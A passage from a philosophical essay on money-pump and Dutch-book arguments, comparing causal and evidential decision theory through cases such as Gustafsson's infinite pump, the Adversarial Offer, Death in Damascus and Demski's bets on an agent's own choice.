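|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
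| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, and the first ten together have an expected value of almost $2. But a buyer who takes them all loses $1 whatever happens. For instance, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the buyer wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. The buyer's beliefs match the true chances and obey the axioms of probability.

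The usual reply is that a rational agent's values must have an upper limit, so that large enough winnings stop being worth the risk. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not impose this limit, since some people seem to have coherent preferences without one. The limit would not help Eve anyway, because her results all lie between −10 and 1.

### Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump

Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers in which refusing one offer stops the rest. In a version with the dean's contracts, the candidate holds contract A and prefers more money to less. The dean offers to add $1 to the contract, then another $1, and so on forever. The candidate can stop at any time and keep the money added so far, but if they accept every offer, they must return all of it and pay $20.

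Each offer looks worth accepting, but Gustafsson shows that rationality cannot require the candidate to accept them all. Suppose it did. At the first offer, the candidate would predict that they would accept all the others and end up with A minus $20. They would prefer to refuse and keep A without paying, so accepting the first offer would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The proof works without a last offer, which backward induction would need as a starting point.

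Rationality might still *permit* accepting every offer. To rule this out, Gustafsson needs a more cautious form of backward induction, under which an agent may not choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. Accepting the first offer could lead to A minus $20, whereas refusing it leads to A, so the candidate should refuse.

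Neither argument protects Eve. When she refuses a slice, Satan offers the next one. So predicting that she will take all the others gives her no reason to refuse this one, since taking it leaves her with −9 and refusing it leaves her with −9.5.

Gustafsson shows that a candidate who always ends a series like this at the first opportunity can still be exploited. Suppose the dean begins by offering to go away for $10, and starts the series of $1 additions only if the candidate refuses. This candidate pays the $10.

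Gustafsson suggests, though only in outline, that the candidate should instead act on a reason they would still find convincing at later offers. One such reason is "I will not pay for what I can keep for free." A candidate who acts on it refuses to pay the $10 and then keeps A. A plan to stop after a million additions fails this test, because nothing is special about a million, and at that point they would want one more. Arntzenius and colleagues say the same about Eve's resolution to stop. But a candidate who follows Gustafsson's advice leaves with less than they would have had by stopping after any number of additions.

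Gustafsson concedes that the candidate is bound to forgo a sure benefit. Wherever they stop, they could have had another dollar, and if they never stop, they lose $20. But if forgoing a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, the candidate would be open to a money-pump argument merely for preferring more money to less. He therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. Petersen's test of invulnerability also counts forgone sure gains, so no agent that always prefers more money could pass it in this series.

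### From the loss to the attitude

Even when the offers are finite, a loss counts against an agent's preferences only if the preferences are to blame for it. Richard Pettigrew attacks the inference from loss to blame in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*. His main example is Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. According to the Dutch-book argument, Joachim will pay £50 for a bet that returns £100 if Sarah is both, and will sell for £40 a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. This leaves him £10 down, and he cannot win it back, because whenever he collects £100 he also owes £100.

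Pettigrew asks what it means to say that Joachim's beliefs "will" lead him to bet this way. He considers six answers and rejects them all.

| Proposed link between belief and bet | Objection |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have the belief and refuse the bet | Beliefs also show in feelings, hopes and plans, so someone could have the belief without betting on it |
| The laws of nature guarantee the bet | No law of nature does this |
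| The belief makes the bet very likely | The complete set of bets may still be unlikely, and the fault may lie in the person's response to the belief |
| Rationality requires the bet | If the beliefs are irrational, rationality requires correcting them first |
| Rationality permits the bet | Once the beliefs are corrected, it does not |
| The belief gives some reason to bet | Perfectly good beliefs can give reasons for choices that lose money together |

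Even if each belief is very likely to lead to its bet, a person may rarely make the whole set of bets. Someone might give each of 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which is true, a probability of 1/1,001. If each belief has an independent 99% chance of leading to its bet, they make all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,163 times. And just as we would criticise the diet and not the love if falling in love made a person eat mud and leaves for a week, we can criticise a bad bet without criticising the belief that led to it.

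The last answer in the table is no better. Someone who believes a car is two years old has some reason to pay £5,000 for it. If they also believe it has done 200,000 miles, they have some reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each reason in turn would lose them £4,500, but neither belief is irrational. Pettigrew thinks the same objections defeat money-pump arguments, with preferences in place of beliefs.

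A defender can answer the objection to "rationality requires the bet" by treating the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose the candidate's circular preferences are rational. Rationality then requires the candidate to act on them, and so to pay the dean $20 for a contract they could have kept for free. Paying is irrational, so the preferences are not rational. It doesn't matter that someone with irrational preferences should correct them before acting, because the proof moves from preference to action only under the assumption that the preferences are rational. Gustafsson's version suits this defence because it concerns agents who are otherwise rational and do not revise their preferences during the series.

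A contradiction shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that our default response to a money pump should be to condemn the agent's way of deciding rather than their preferences. The candidate could then keep their circular preferences and choose in a different way, such as by resolute choice, but would face Gustafsson's objections to it.

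### Whether a series of choices can be irrational

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, each made at a particular moment, and uses this to rebut money-pump arguments. On this view, a series of choices can be bad for the agent even though none of them is irrational.

Arntzenius and colleagues also reject rules of rationality that apply only to a whole series of decisions. They argue that such rules could not motivate anyone, because people face one decision at a time. In their example, Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is always indifferent, and he happens to say "0" every time. They hold that Fred was irrational not to form an intention at the start if he could have formed one that would have made winning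 more likely. Otherwise, they find nothing irrational in what he did.

Gustafsson also traces irrationality over a period to particular moments, as he did with the apple and the orange, but he takes a knowing loss as proof that there was a mistake at one of those moments. In the candidate's case he blames the preferences, so Hedden's point about decisions is not enough to refute him. A critic must also deny that the payment shows any irrationality, as Levi did when he called it a tax.

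If Eve pays Satan to leave, however, three claims cannot all be true: that her preferences and choices are all rational, that a person who is rational at every moment is rational overall, and that knowingly paying for what one could have kept is always irrational. The view of Arntzenius and colleagues implies that paying can be rational. Those who believe in rules for whole series of choices can say that Eve is irrational overall though not at any moment. An evidentialist who thinks Eve's choices are linked can say that she would be wrong to take the slices. The candidate's preferences are easier to blame than Eve's, because circular preferences look suspect even before anyone exploits them, whereas Eve only wants to stay in Eden and eat as much apple as she can.

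## Two boxes sold to a causal decision theorist

A defender of money pumps can set Eve's case aside because exploiting her takes infinitely many offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who loses money in at most two. His preferences are as orderly as Eve's. He wants only money and values every dollar equally, so if something is wrong with him, it is probably causal decision theory, the theory he uses to choose.

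### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or none. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes hold $3. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other device whose result she could not predict.

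| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the buyer takes B1. There is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left B1 empty, so the box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. The buyer paid $1 for it, so his expected loss is $0.25, which is also the seller's expected profit. The same is true of B2. A buyer who follows EDT uses these probabilities and so refuses both boxes.

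CDT uses the buyer's probabilities before he counts his own act as evidence, because nothing he does now can change yesterday's prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1 and B2, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase. A box holds money unless she predicted that he would take it:

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, the probabilities that B1 and B2 hold money add up to 1 + p₀. This sum is at least 1, so at least one box holds money with probability 1/2 or more. Buying that box for $1 has an expected gain of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while buying nothing gains $0. CDT therefore requires the buyer to buy a box, whatever he thinks the seller predicted. For example, if he thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted he would buy B1, a 30% chance for B2 and a 10% chance for no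 purchase, he values B2 at 0.7 × $3 = $2.10 and buys it for $1.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the critic that he should expect a loss. He can now treat his purchase as evidence, and he thinks his box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents in expectation. He knew before buying that he would come to think this, so it is hard for a causalist to dismiss the expected loss as the critic's own figure.

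The seller could still profit with much less accurate predictions. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Buying a box is still the better choice under CDT if the amount is above $2, and the seller still gains on average if it is below the upper limit. With 55% accuracy, she could use $2.10. The buyer then values at least one box at no less than 5 cents above its price, and the seller makes an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or 5.5 cents.

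### A payment on Monday

The seller might turn the expected loss into a sure one by offering to take the box back for a small fee, since the buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he makes it. But a buyer who foresees this may not buy in the first place. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an offer before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

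The buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, though he may not know which one. Because that purchase is still in the future, he estimates its result as an outsider would, at an expected loss of $0.25. Paying costs him a certain $0.20, which is less, so he pays. He could have kept the $0.20 by refusing both offers.

The payment meets each clause of Gustafsson's definition.

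| Clause | In the buyer's case |
|---|---|
| (i) The result is a souring of what the agent could have kept | He has the money he started with, less $0.20 |
| (ii) The agent prefers the unsoured version | He wants more money |
| (iii) One available plan turns down every offer, and another leads to the loss | He could refuse on both days, or pay on Monday |
| (iv) The agent knows the whole problem in advance | He knows both offers and how the seller fills the boxes |

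The buyer doesn't know what is in the boxes, but this doesn't affect a loss he takes on Monday. The seller doesn't need to know either if an outside predictor fills the boxes.

Clause (iii) is the easiest to dispute, because the buyer knows on Monday that he would not carry out a plan to refuse both offers. The professorship candidate likewise knew that they would not turn down contract C. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent could follow it intentionally at each step, and nothing will prevent the buyer from refusing on Tuesday. Levi thought that the candidate could only predict their later choices, and he would raise the same objection here.

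The pump is forcing, since CDT requires the buyer to purchase a box on Tuesday and therefore to pay on Monday. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, only Tuesday's choice needs to follow CDT, because a person who used EDT on Monday but expected to use CDT on Tuesday would also pay. Gustafsson could blame the candidate's preferences, since a candidate with orderly ones would have kept contract A. But this buyer, with the same preferences and beliefs, would keep his 20 cents if he followed EDT on both days.

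To collect another 20 cents, the seller needs a new prediction, two newly filled boxes and another Monday. The buyer must also still follow CDT and believe that she can predict him. He never reaches Tuesday's offer, so he never sees whether her prediction was right, and she learns nothing new about how he chooses. A weekly round would cost him $10.40 a year. That loss is unlikely to change how much he cares about money, whereas the dean's plan to repeat the trades was vulnerable to such a change.

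### Whether the seller can predict him

A seller who guessed at random which of the two boxes a causal decision theorist will buy would be right half the time, and any improvement on that is enough for her. This weakens the defence that nobody could predict him well enough. People are not very good at being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. They also imagine that the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. She could predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that such a program cannot follow CDT.

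A causal decision theorist might respond that the theory is not meant for cases like this, so its failure here should not count against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory at its best.

A buyer with a coin that the seller cannot predict could let it choose between the boxes. He would then have at least an even chance of finding $3 and would gain at least 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires him to toss the coin, because a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, and the better box is worth at least that much. At best, tossing ties with choosing a box directly, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically is still easy to predict.

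Some causal decision theorists may prefer to toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The seller could leave both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, since the decision to use a coin may be as predictable as any other, but this does not work reliably because the buyer may suspect that the boxes are empty and refuse to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, or even detect that he is choosing at random in his head, and who removes the money if he does. Tossing would now *cause* the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it. The buyer then chooses a box without randomizing, as in the original case.

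The two authors argue that watching for a coin toss is no harder to imagine than predicting a choice. That may be true, but the case now needs a seller who can monitor the buyer's thoughts and empty the boxes in time, where the original needed only one who was slightly better than chance. Gustafsson's approach requires only that a case be possible, so the argument still holds. The practical warning that people have an incentive to exploit causal decision theorists applies mainly to those who do not randomise.

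### Death in Damascus

The buyer's difficulty is much older than the Adversarial Offer. Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. Death keeps an appointment book that lists a time and place for each person, based on reliable predictions made weeks ahead. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and he survives if the book names the other city.

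If he thinks the book probably lists Damascus, then under CDT he should ride to Aleppo. But once he expects to ride to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. As soon as he decides to stay, Aleppo looks safer again. The Adversarial Offer has the same structure, but the stakes are money instead of a life, and there is an extra option that corresponds to going to neither city.

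Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* adds a third option to the original story. A merchant offers, for a small fee, a coin toss that will send the man to one city or the other, and Death cannot predict the result. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay, since the coin gives him an even chance of survival and Death will almost certainly find him if he chooses for himself. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* calculates what CDT recommends if survival is worth 10 units. The toss is worth 5 minus the fee, and CDT values at least one of the cities at 5 or more, so it rejects the toss however small the fee. For the same reason, the buyer with the two boxes would not pay a cent for the coin that would turn his expected loss into a gain.

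Lu defends CDT. In the story, Death has extraordinary powers of prediction but cannot predict the coin, and Lu argues that the story is incomplete unless it explains how Death makes his predictions. Once we consider possible explanations, it is no longer clear that the man should toss the coin, and Lu thinks causalists may reasonably accept what CDT recommends. It is fair to demand an explanation when the predictor is Death, but that demand has less force against a seller who needs to be right only 55% of the time.

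### Deliberating until nothing changes

The man in Damascus need not act on the first answer that CDT gives him. Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation in which each answer becomes new evidence. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets out the steps:

1. Calculate the expected value of each act, using present beliefs.
2. Raise the probability of doing the act that looks best.
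3. Adjust beliefs about the prediction to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The resting point is called an equilibrium. If Death's book is equally reliable about both cities, the man in Damascus reaches equilibrium when he thinks he is as likely to go to one city as the other. Each city is then equally likely to be in the book, so neither looks better.

Armendt compares three views of what this equilibrium is for. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must be in equilibrium when making a decision, and then acts as if tossing a coin weighted to match the equilibrium probabilities. James Joyce argues that people should use all the free information available before they act, including information from their own deliberation, and that this leads them to equilibrium, where they can pick any of the tied acts. Armendt thinks CDT does not need an added requirement to reach equilibrium.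 It gives the right advice for a person's beliefs at each moment, and someone who stops early because deliberating has drawbacks can act rationally on the beliefs they have.

None of the three views leads the buyer to refuse. The proof that some box is worth at least 50 cents more than its price applies whatever he believes while deliberating, so buying one of the boxes always looks better to him than refusing. As he deliberates, his probability of refusing falls to zero, and he ends up indifferent between B1 and B2. If the seller cannot predict how he will break the tie, he gains at least 50 cents on average. If she can predict it 75% of the time, he loses 25 cents on average, just as he would have without deliberating.

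Ratificationism builds the demand for stability into the theory. An act is ratifiable if CDT would still recommend it to an agent who knew they would do it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem, but no act is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who knows he will take B1 thinks B1 is probably empty and would rather have B2, and the reverse is true if he knows he will take B2. If he knows he will refuse, he thinks each box holds $3 with a probability of at least 0.75, which makes it worth at least $1.25 more than its price, so he would rather buy one.

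If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes is ratifiable, and he profits. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a decision theory should also work for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. In the variant where the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, tossing is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who knew he was going to toss would rather not buy.

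### A causalist's reply to the Monday offer

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer rely on the beliefs he held before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest expected value at the moment of choice. No option meets this condition on Tuesday, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He will even do better than a follower of EDT, who refuses both offers and gets nothing.

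If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, then even indecision is unstable, and Schwarz admits that the problem has no equilibrium. He considers two responses. One is that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, so the buyer should refuse on both days. The other is that no option is rationally permitted or forbidden. It could then make sense to pay on Monday if the buyer, for some reason, expects to buy a box on Tuesday.

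The first response gives a sensible answer, but it does not come from CDT. By CDT's calculation, refusing is always at least 50 cents worse than buying one of the boxes, so Schwarz would need another principle under which the buyer should refuse. With the second response, the pump is no longer forcing, because the theory does not require the purchase that the buyer pays to avoid. But this response leaves him without advice in a case where refusing would cost him nothing.

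Schwarz thinks a different case, by J. Dmitri Gallow, is harder for CDT. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box holds $0, the next one holds $100, and the one before it holds −$100. Suppose the agent has taken A. If the predictor foresaw a swap to B, A holds −$100 and B holds $0. If the predictor foresaw no swap, A holds $0 and B holds $100. Either way B is worth $100 more than A, so an agent who follows CDT pays $60 to swap. If the predictor never errs, that agent loses $60 for certain. An agent who follows EDT keeps A and breaks even.

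Schwarz replies that the setup favours followers of EDT much as Newcomb's problem does. The causalist's box A holds −$100, so keeping it would have been worse than paying to swap, while the evidentialist's box A holds $0. The two sides disagree about whether the causalist could have kept $0. This disagreement does not affect the Monday offer, because a buyer who refuses both offers keeps his money whatever the seller predicted. Both sides therefore have to recognise the 20 cents as a fee.

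### The Frustrater and the two rooms

Jack Spencer reaches a similar result without any buying or selling. His argument starts from The Frustrater, a case that Spencer and Wells had introduced in *Why Take Both Boxes?* An agent can take an envelope that contains $40, or one of two opaque boxes that together hold $100. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, the other holds the full $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box holds $50.

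According to CDT, the values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and the agent should never take the envelope. But an agent who takes a box usually gets nothing. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice between two rooms. The agent gets $35 in the first and faces The Frustrater in the second. An agent who knows they follow CDT expects to leave the second room with almost nothing, so they choose the $35.

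Spencer objects that this violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision with an option they know would yield a given sum to a decision in which every option yields the same smaller sum. The agent can take $40 in the second room, so a rational agent should prefer that room to $35. The principle applies only to perfectly rational agents, since a person who expects to choose badly may sensibly avoid having more options. Spencer argues that a rational agent never has to protect themselves from their own choices, as an agent who follows CDT does.

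The agent in the two rooms forgoes $5 but pays nothing. The buyer on Monday breaks the same principle and does pay. Paying the fee makes him certain to lose 20 cents, whereas if he refused, he could later guarantee himself $0 by buying nothing.

Solomon defends the causalists by replying that people favour the envelope because they dislike risk. Deliberation alone drives the probability of taking the envelope to zero, but a causalist can also adopt Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to the worst results. Solomon's example uses a 90% accurate predictor and an agent who, for each better result, squares the probability of doing at least that well. Deliberation then ends with the agent about 85% likely to take the envelope, although all three options are tied. Someone who expects to take the envelope has no reason to choose the $35 room.

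Risk aversion helps the buyer less when he is offered the two boxes. If he squares probabilities, buying a box that holds $3 with probability P is worth 3P² − 1 dollars more to him than buying nothing. At P = 1/2 that is −$0.25, so a buyer who acts on his first impression might refuse. But the more he expects to refuse, the more likely it becomes that both boxes are full. If he is sure he will refuse, P is at least 0.75, and buying either box looks at least 69 cents better than buying nothing. Assuming that the seller's errors are spread evenly, his deliberation settles on only about a 5% probability of refusing. Risk aversion helps more in the Frustrater, because a box holds only $10 more than the envelope when the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope.

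### Declining to put one number on each box

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a change to CDT that would avoid the loss. The buyer may have no good reason to settle on exact values for p₀, p₁ and p₂. He could instead consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 probably is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He can foresee this on Monday, so he has no reason to pay the 20 cents. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more on any set of probabilities.

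This works only if his beliefs are vague enough. He will refuse B1 only if at least one of his sets of probabilities gives it less than a one-in-three chance of holding $3, and the same goes for B2. Suppose he has studied the seller's past predictions and is sure that each box has a 40% to 60% chance of holding $3. Then even the lowest expected value, 0.4 × $3 = $1.20, is more than the price, so he buys.

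The pessimistic rule also conflicts with the idea that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary, because whenever one is empty, the other is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley, who argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not accept either of two such bets. An agent can therefore refuse both boxes in the Adversarial Offer without becoming a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle, which the standard argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes relies on, but they defend taking both on other grounds. The Adversarial Offer therefore counts more directly against CDT's way of calculating expected value than against taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

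### Whether anything happens between Monday and Tuesday

A causalist could also accept the payment and argue that an agent may reasonably evaluate an act differently at different times. CDT already does this in Newcomb's problem if the predictor bases the forecast on a brain scan. Before the scan, CDT recommends paying to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put in the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, a causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000, the difference between the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. After the scan, CDT recommends taking both boxes. Few philosophers consider this change in its advice an objection to CDT.

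Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that such a change is harmless when an event explains it. The scan ends the agent's causal control over the opaque box, so the agent can reasonably choose differently before and after it. They point out that EDT has a similar reversal when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, once the agent first sees the contents. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no control over the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing about them overnight. The only difference is that the purchase is a future act on Monday and a present one on Tuesday. Abram Demski uses the same difference to sell an agent bets on the result of its own choice.

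Schwarz would answer that the difference between present and future acts matters. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he argues that we directly control only what we do now, and should treat our later acts like another person's. A series of choices can then turn out worse than some other series even though no single choice was a mistake. The same happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

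In Newcomb Insurance, a case Ahmed uses against causal decision theory, the agent chooses between the boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. The agent may end up with a guaranteed $25 when another pair of choices would have guaranteed $75. Spencer discusses a variation in which the agent loses money. The transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. The agent then has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

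| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet for the prediction | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet against it | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet for the prediction | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet against it | $135 | −$65 |

The agent knows they will bet that the prediction was right, since the predictor is reliable. If they think both predictions equally likely, taking one box is worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15, so they take both and lose $15 for certain. Taking one box and betting against the prediction would have guaranteed them $25. This is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because the agent cannot turn down both the boxes and the bet. Spencer does not think the agent is irrational. The earlier and later selves rank the outcomes differently, because the later self knows which boxes the agent took and treats that as evidence. Each does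 the best it can by its own beliefs, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Spencer shows that this defence fails in the case of the two rooms, and it fails for the buyer in the same way. Suppose that on Monday the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller predicted B1 and a 50% chance that the seller predicted B2. If he applied CDT's method to complete plans, refusing the fee and buying either box would be worth 50 cents, refusing both offers would be worth nothing, and paying the fee would be worth −20 cents. He would rank the plans in the same order on Tuesday, before he leans towards either box. The buyer pays the fee even though he would rank that plan last on both days.

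The buyer pays the fee on Monday because he cannot choose a complete plan that day. He can only predict what he will do on Tuesday, and he counts a predicted purchase as evidence that the box is empty. A version of CDT that evaluates whole policies would avoid the fee, though he would still buy a box under it if the seller made only the Tuesday offer. Schwarz is right that the buyer lacks direct control over Tuesday's choice. But a person who pays to prevent someone else's purchase usually thinks the purchase is a mistake, and on Monday CDT leads the buyer to that view of his own purchase.

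## Bets placed before and during a choice

The buyer of the two boxes values a purchase differently on Monday and Tuesday. Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argues that a bookie can profit from any such difference. CDT chooses by an act's causal expectation, which is the value the agent expects the act to bring about. EDT chooses by its conditional expectation, which is the value the agent expects given that it performs the act. Demski claims that whenever the two expectations differ for an act the agent might perform, a bookie can trade the same bet with the agent twice and leave the agent with a sure loss.

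The timing of the trades makes the money pump possible. Before the decision, the agent treats its own act as a chance event, like tomorrow's weather, so it values a bet on the act by its conditional expectation. During the decision, trading the bet is part of the act, so the agent compares "go left and sell the bet" with "go left and keep it". Under CDT, it considers only what each would cause.

Demski's first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses the man in Damascus, with one bet offered during the decision and another just after it. While choosing a city, the man can pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. CDT gives him an even chance of surviving in either city, so he values the bet at 1.5 and buys it. Once he has chosen, he is sure that Death will find him, so he accepts half a unit in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The 3-unit payments cancel, and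 he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies. He buys the first bet even if he foresees the second offer, because the bookie makes that offer either way. He knows he will make the promise anyway, so the first bet still looks worth buying.

### A cosmic ray on the right-hand path

In the comments, Alex Appel objected that this works for Death in Damascus but not for every case where the two expectations differ. In Appel's counterexample, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A cosmic ray may hit the agent, making it lose 1,000 units and go right by mistake. Demski puts the chance of a ray at one in a million, and the chance that the agent goes right as a random experiment at one in a billion.

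Going right does not attract cosmic rays, so the agent's causal expectation for the right path is about −10. But if it learned that it had gone right, it would conclude that a ray had almost certainly hit it, so its conditional expectation is about −1,010. Demski proposes two bets:

| Time of the offer | The agent receives | The agent gives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit it | 1 millionth of a unit |
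| During the decision | 0.1 millionths of a unit | 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit it |

Before the decision, the agent values the first bet at 2 millionths of a unit and the bet costs 1 millionth, so the agent accepts. During the decision, it prefers the left path, where it would never have to pay the 2 units, so it expects to gain from the second bet without risk. The two bets cancel, leaving the agent with a net loss of 0.9 millionths of a unit.

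The loss is certain only if the second bet stays in force when a ray strikes. The agent accepted that bet as part of going left. If it were considering the right path, it would still expect a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, so the promise would have an expected cost of 2 millionths of a unit and it would refuse. If a ray switches the agent from "go left and accept" to just "go right", the agent collects 2 units and owes nothing. Over a million rounds, the bookie would then make about 0.9 units and lose about 2.

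### The revised argument

Demski later published a more general version, using a contract that looks worthless to a causal decision theorist whichever act the agent is considering. Let C be the agent's causal expectation for some act, E its conditional expectation for that act, and p the probability that it will perform the act. Suppose C is higher than E.

1. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a contract for a price of 2d. If the agent performs the act, the contract pays C minus the value that the agent actually gets from the decision. If it does anything else, the contract is void.
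2. The agent expects to get only E if it performs the act, so it values the contract at p × (C − E). It buys if 2d is less than this.
3. During the decision, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for d. Each act now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
4. If the agent is considering the act in question, CDT tells it to expect C, so the contract is worth C − C = 0. If it is considering another act, the contract is void. Either way, it prefers to sell.
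5. The agent has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d whatever happens.

If E is higher than C, the contract pays the value the agent gets minus C, and the rest is the same.

In the cosmic-ray case, the contract pays about 1,000 units if a ray sends the agent right, so it is worth about a thousandth of a unit beforehand. The bookie could sell it to the agent for 0.0008 units and buy it back for 0.0004. The agent would now sell even as part of going right, because the contract already allows for the small chance of a ray on that path.

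The bookie has no inside information. He can set the price without predicting the act, using only C, E and p, which the agent also knows. What the agent learns by making up its mind doesn't excuse the loss either. Demski points out that the agent sells the contract whichever act it chooses, so it could have known beforehand that it wouldn't want to keep the contract.

That answer reveals a gap in the revised version. An agent that looks ahead will see that it is about to pay 2d for something it will sell for d, and will refuse. The bookie can close the gap with the method from Damascus. During the decision, he offers the agent d, whether or not it holds the contract, in return for a promise to pay whatever the contract would pay. Under CDT the agent accepts. It foresees this, and beforehand expects the promise alone to cost it p × (C − E) − d on average, which is more than d. Buying the contract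 limits its loss to exactly d, so it buys protection against its own later choice, as the buyer of the two boxes did when he paid the Monday fee.

An agent that follows EDT avoids the loss because it uses the same expectation both times. If it buys the contract and then performs the act, it still values the contract at C − E, so it won't sell for d.

### Bets large enough to change the decision

Adding bets to a decision creates a new decision, in which the two expectations may no longer differ. Appel gave an example in which the agent pays 1 unit for a bet that returns 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits it. Going right is now worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. An agent that was working properly would go right, so going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray.

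Demski answers by keeping the bets smaller than the differences in value between the acts, which still leaves a sure loss, however tiny. He also has to assume that buying the contract does not change the probability of the act, and that splitting each act into two versions leaves its total probability the same. He admits that this isn't completely convincing, but compares it to ordinary Dutch books, where nobody asks whether buying a ticket on a statement makes the statement more likely. People can bet on an election in which they also vote. The assumption is least plausible when two acts are exactly tied, since even a tiny bet could then decide between them.

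Arif Ahmed's case Psycho Insurance shows how a large bet can rescue a causalist. An agent may press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected the press and gains $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

| | Predictor expected a press | Predictor expected no press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
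| Press, no bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, no bet | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist who thinks the predictor probably expected a press is certain to lose 50 cents. The agent trusts the predictor, so it knows that it will take the bet afterwards. With that bet included, pressing loses $0.50 and not pressing would probably lose $1.50, so the agent presses.

 

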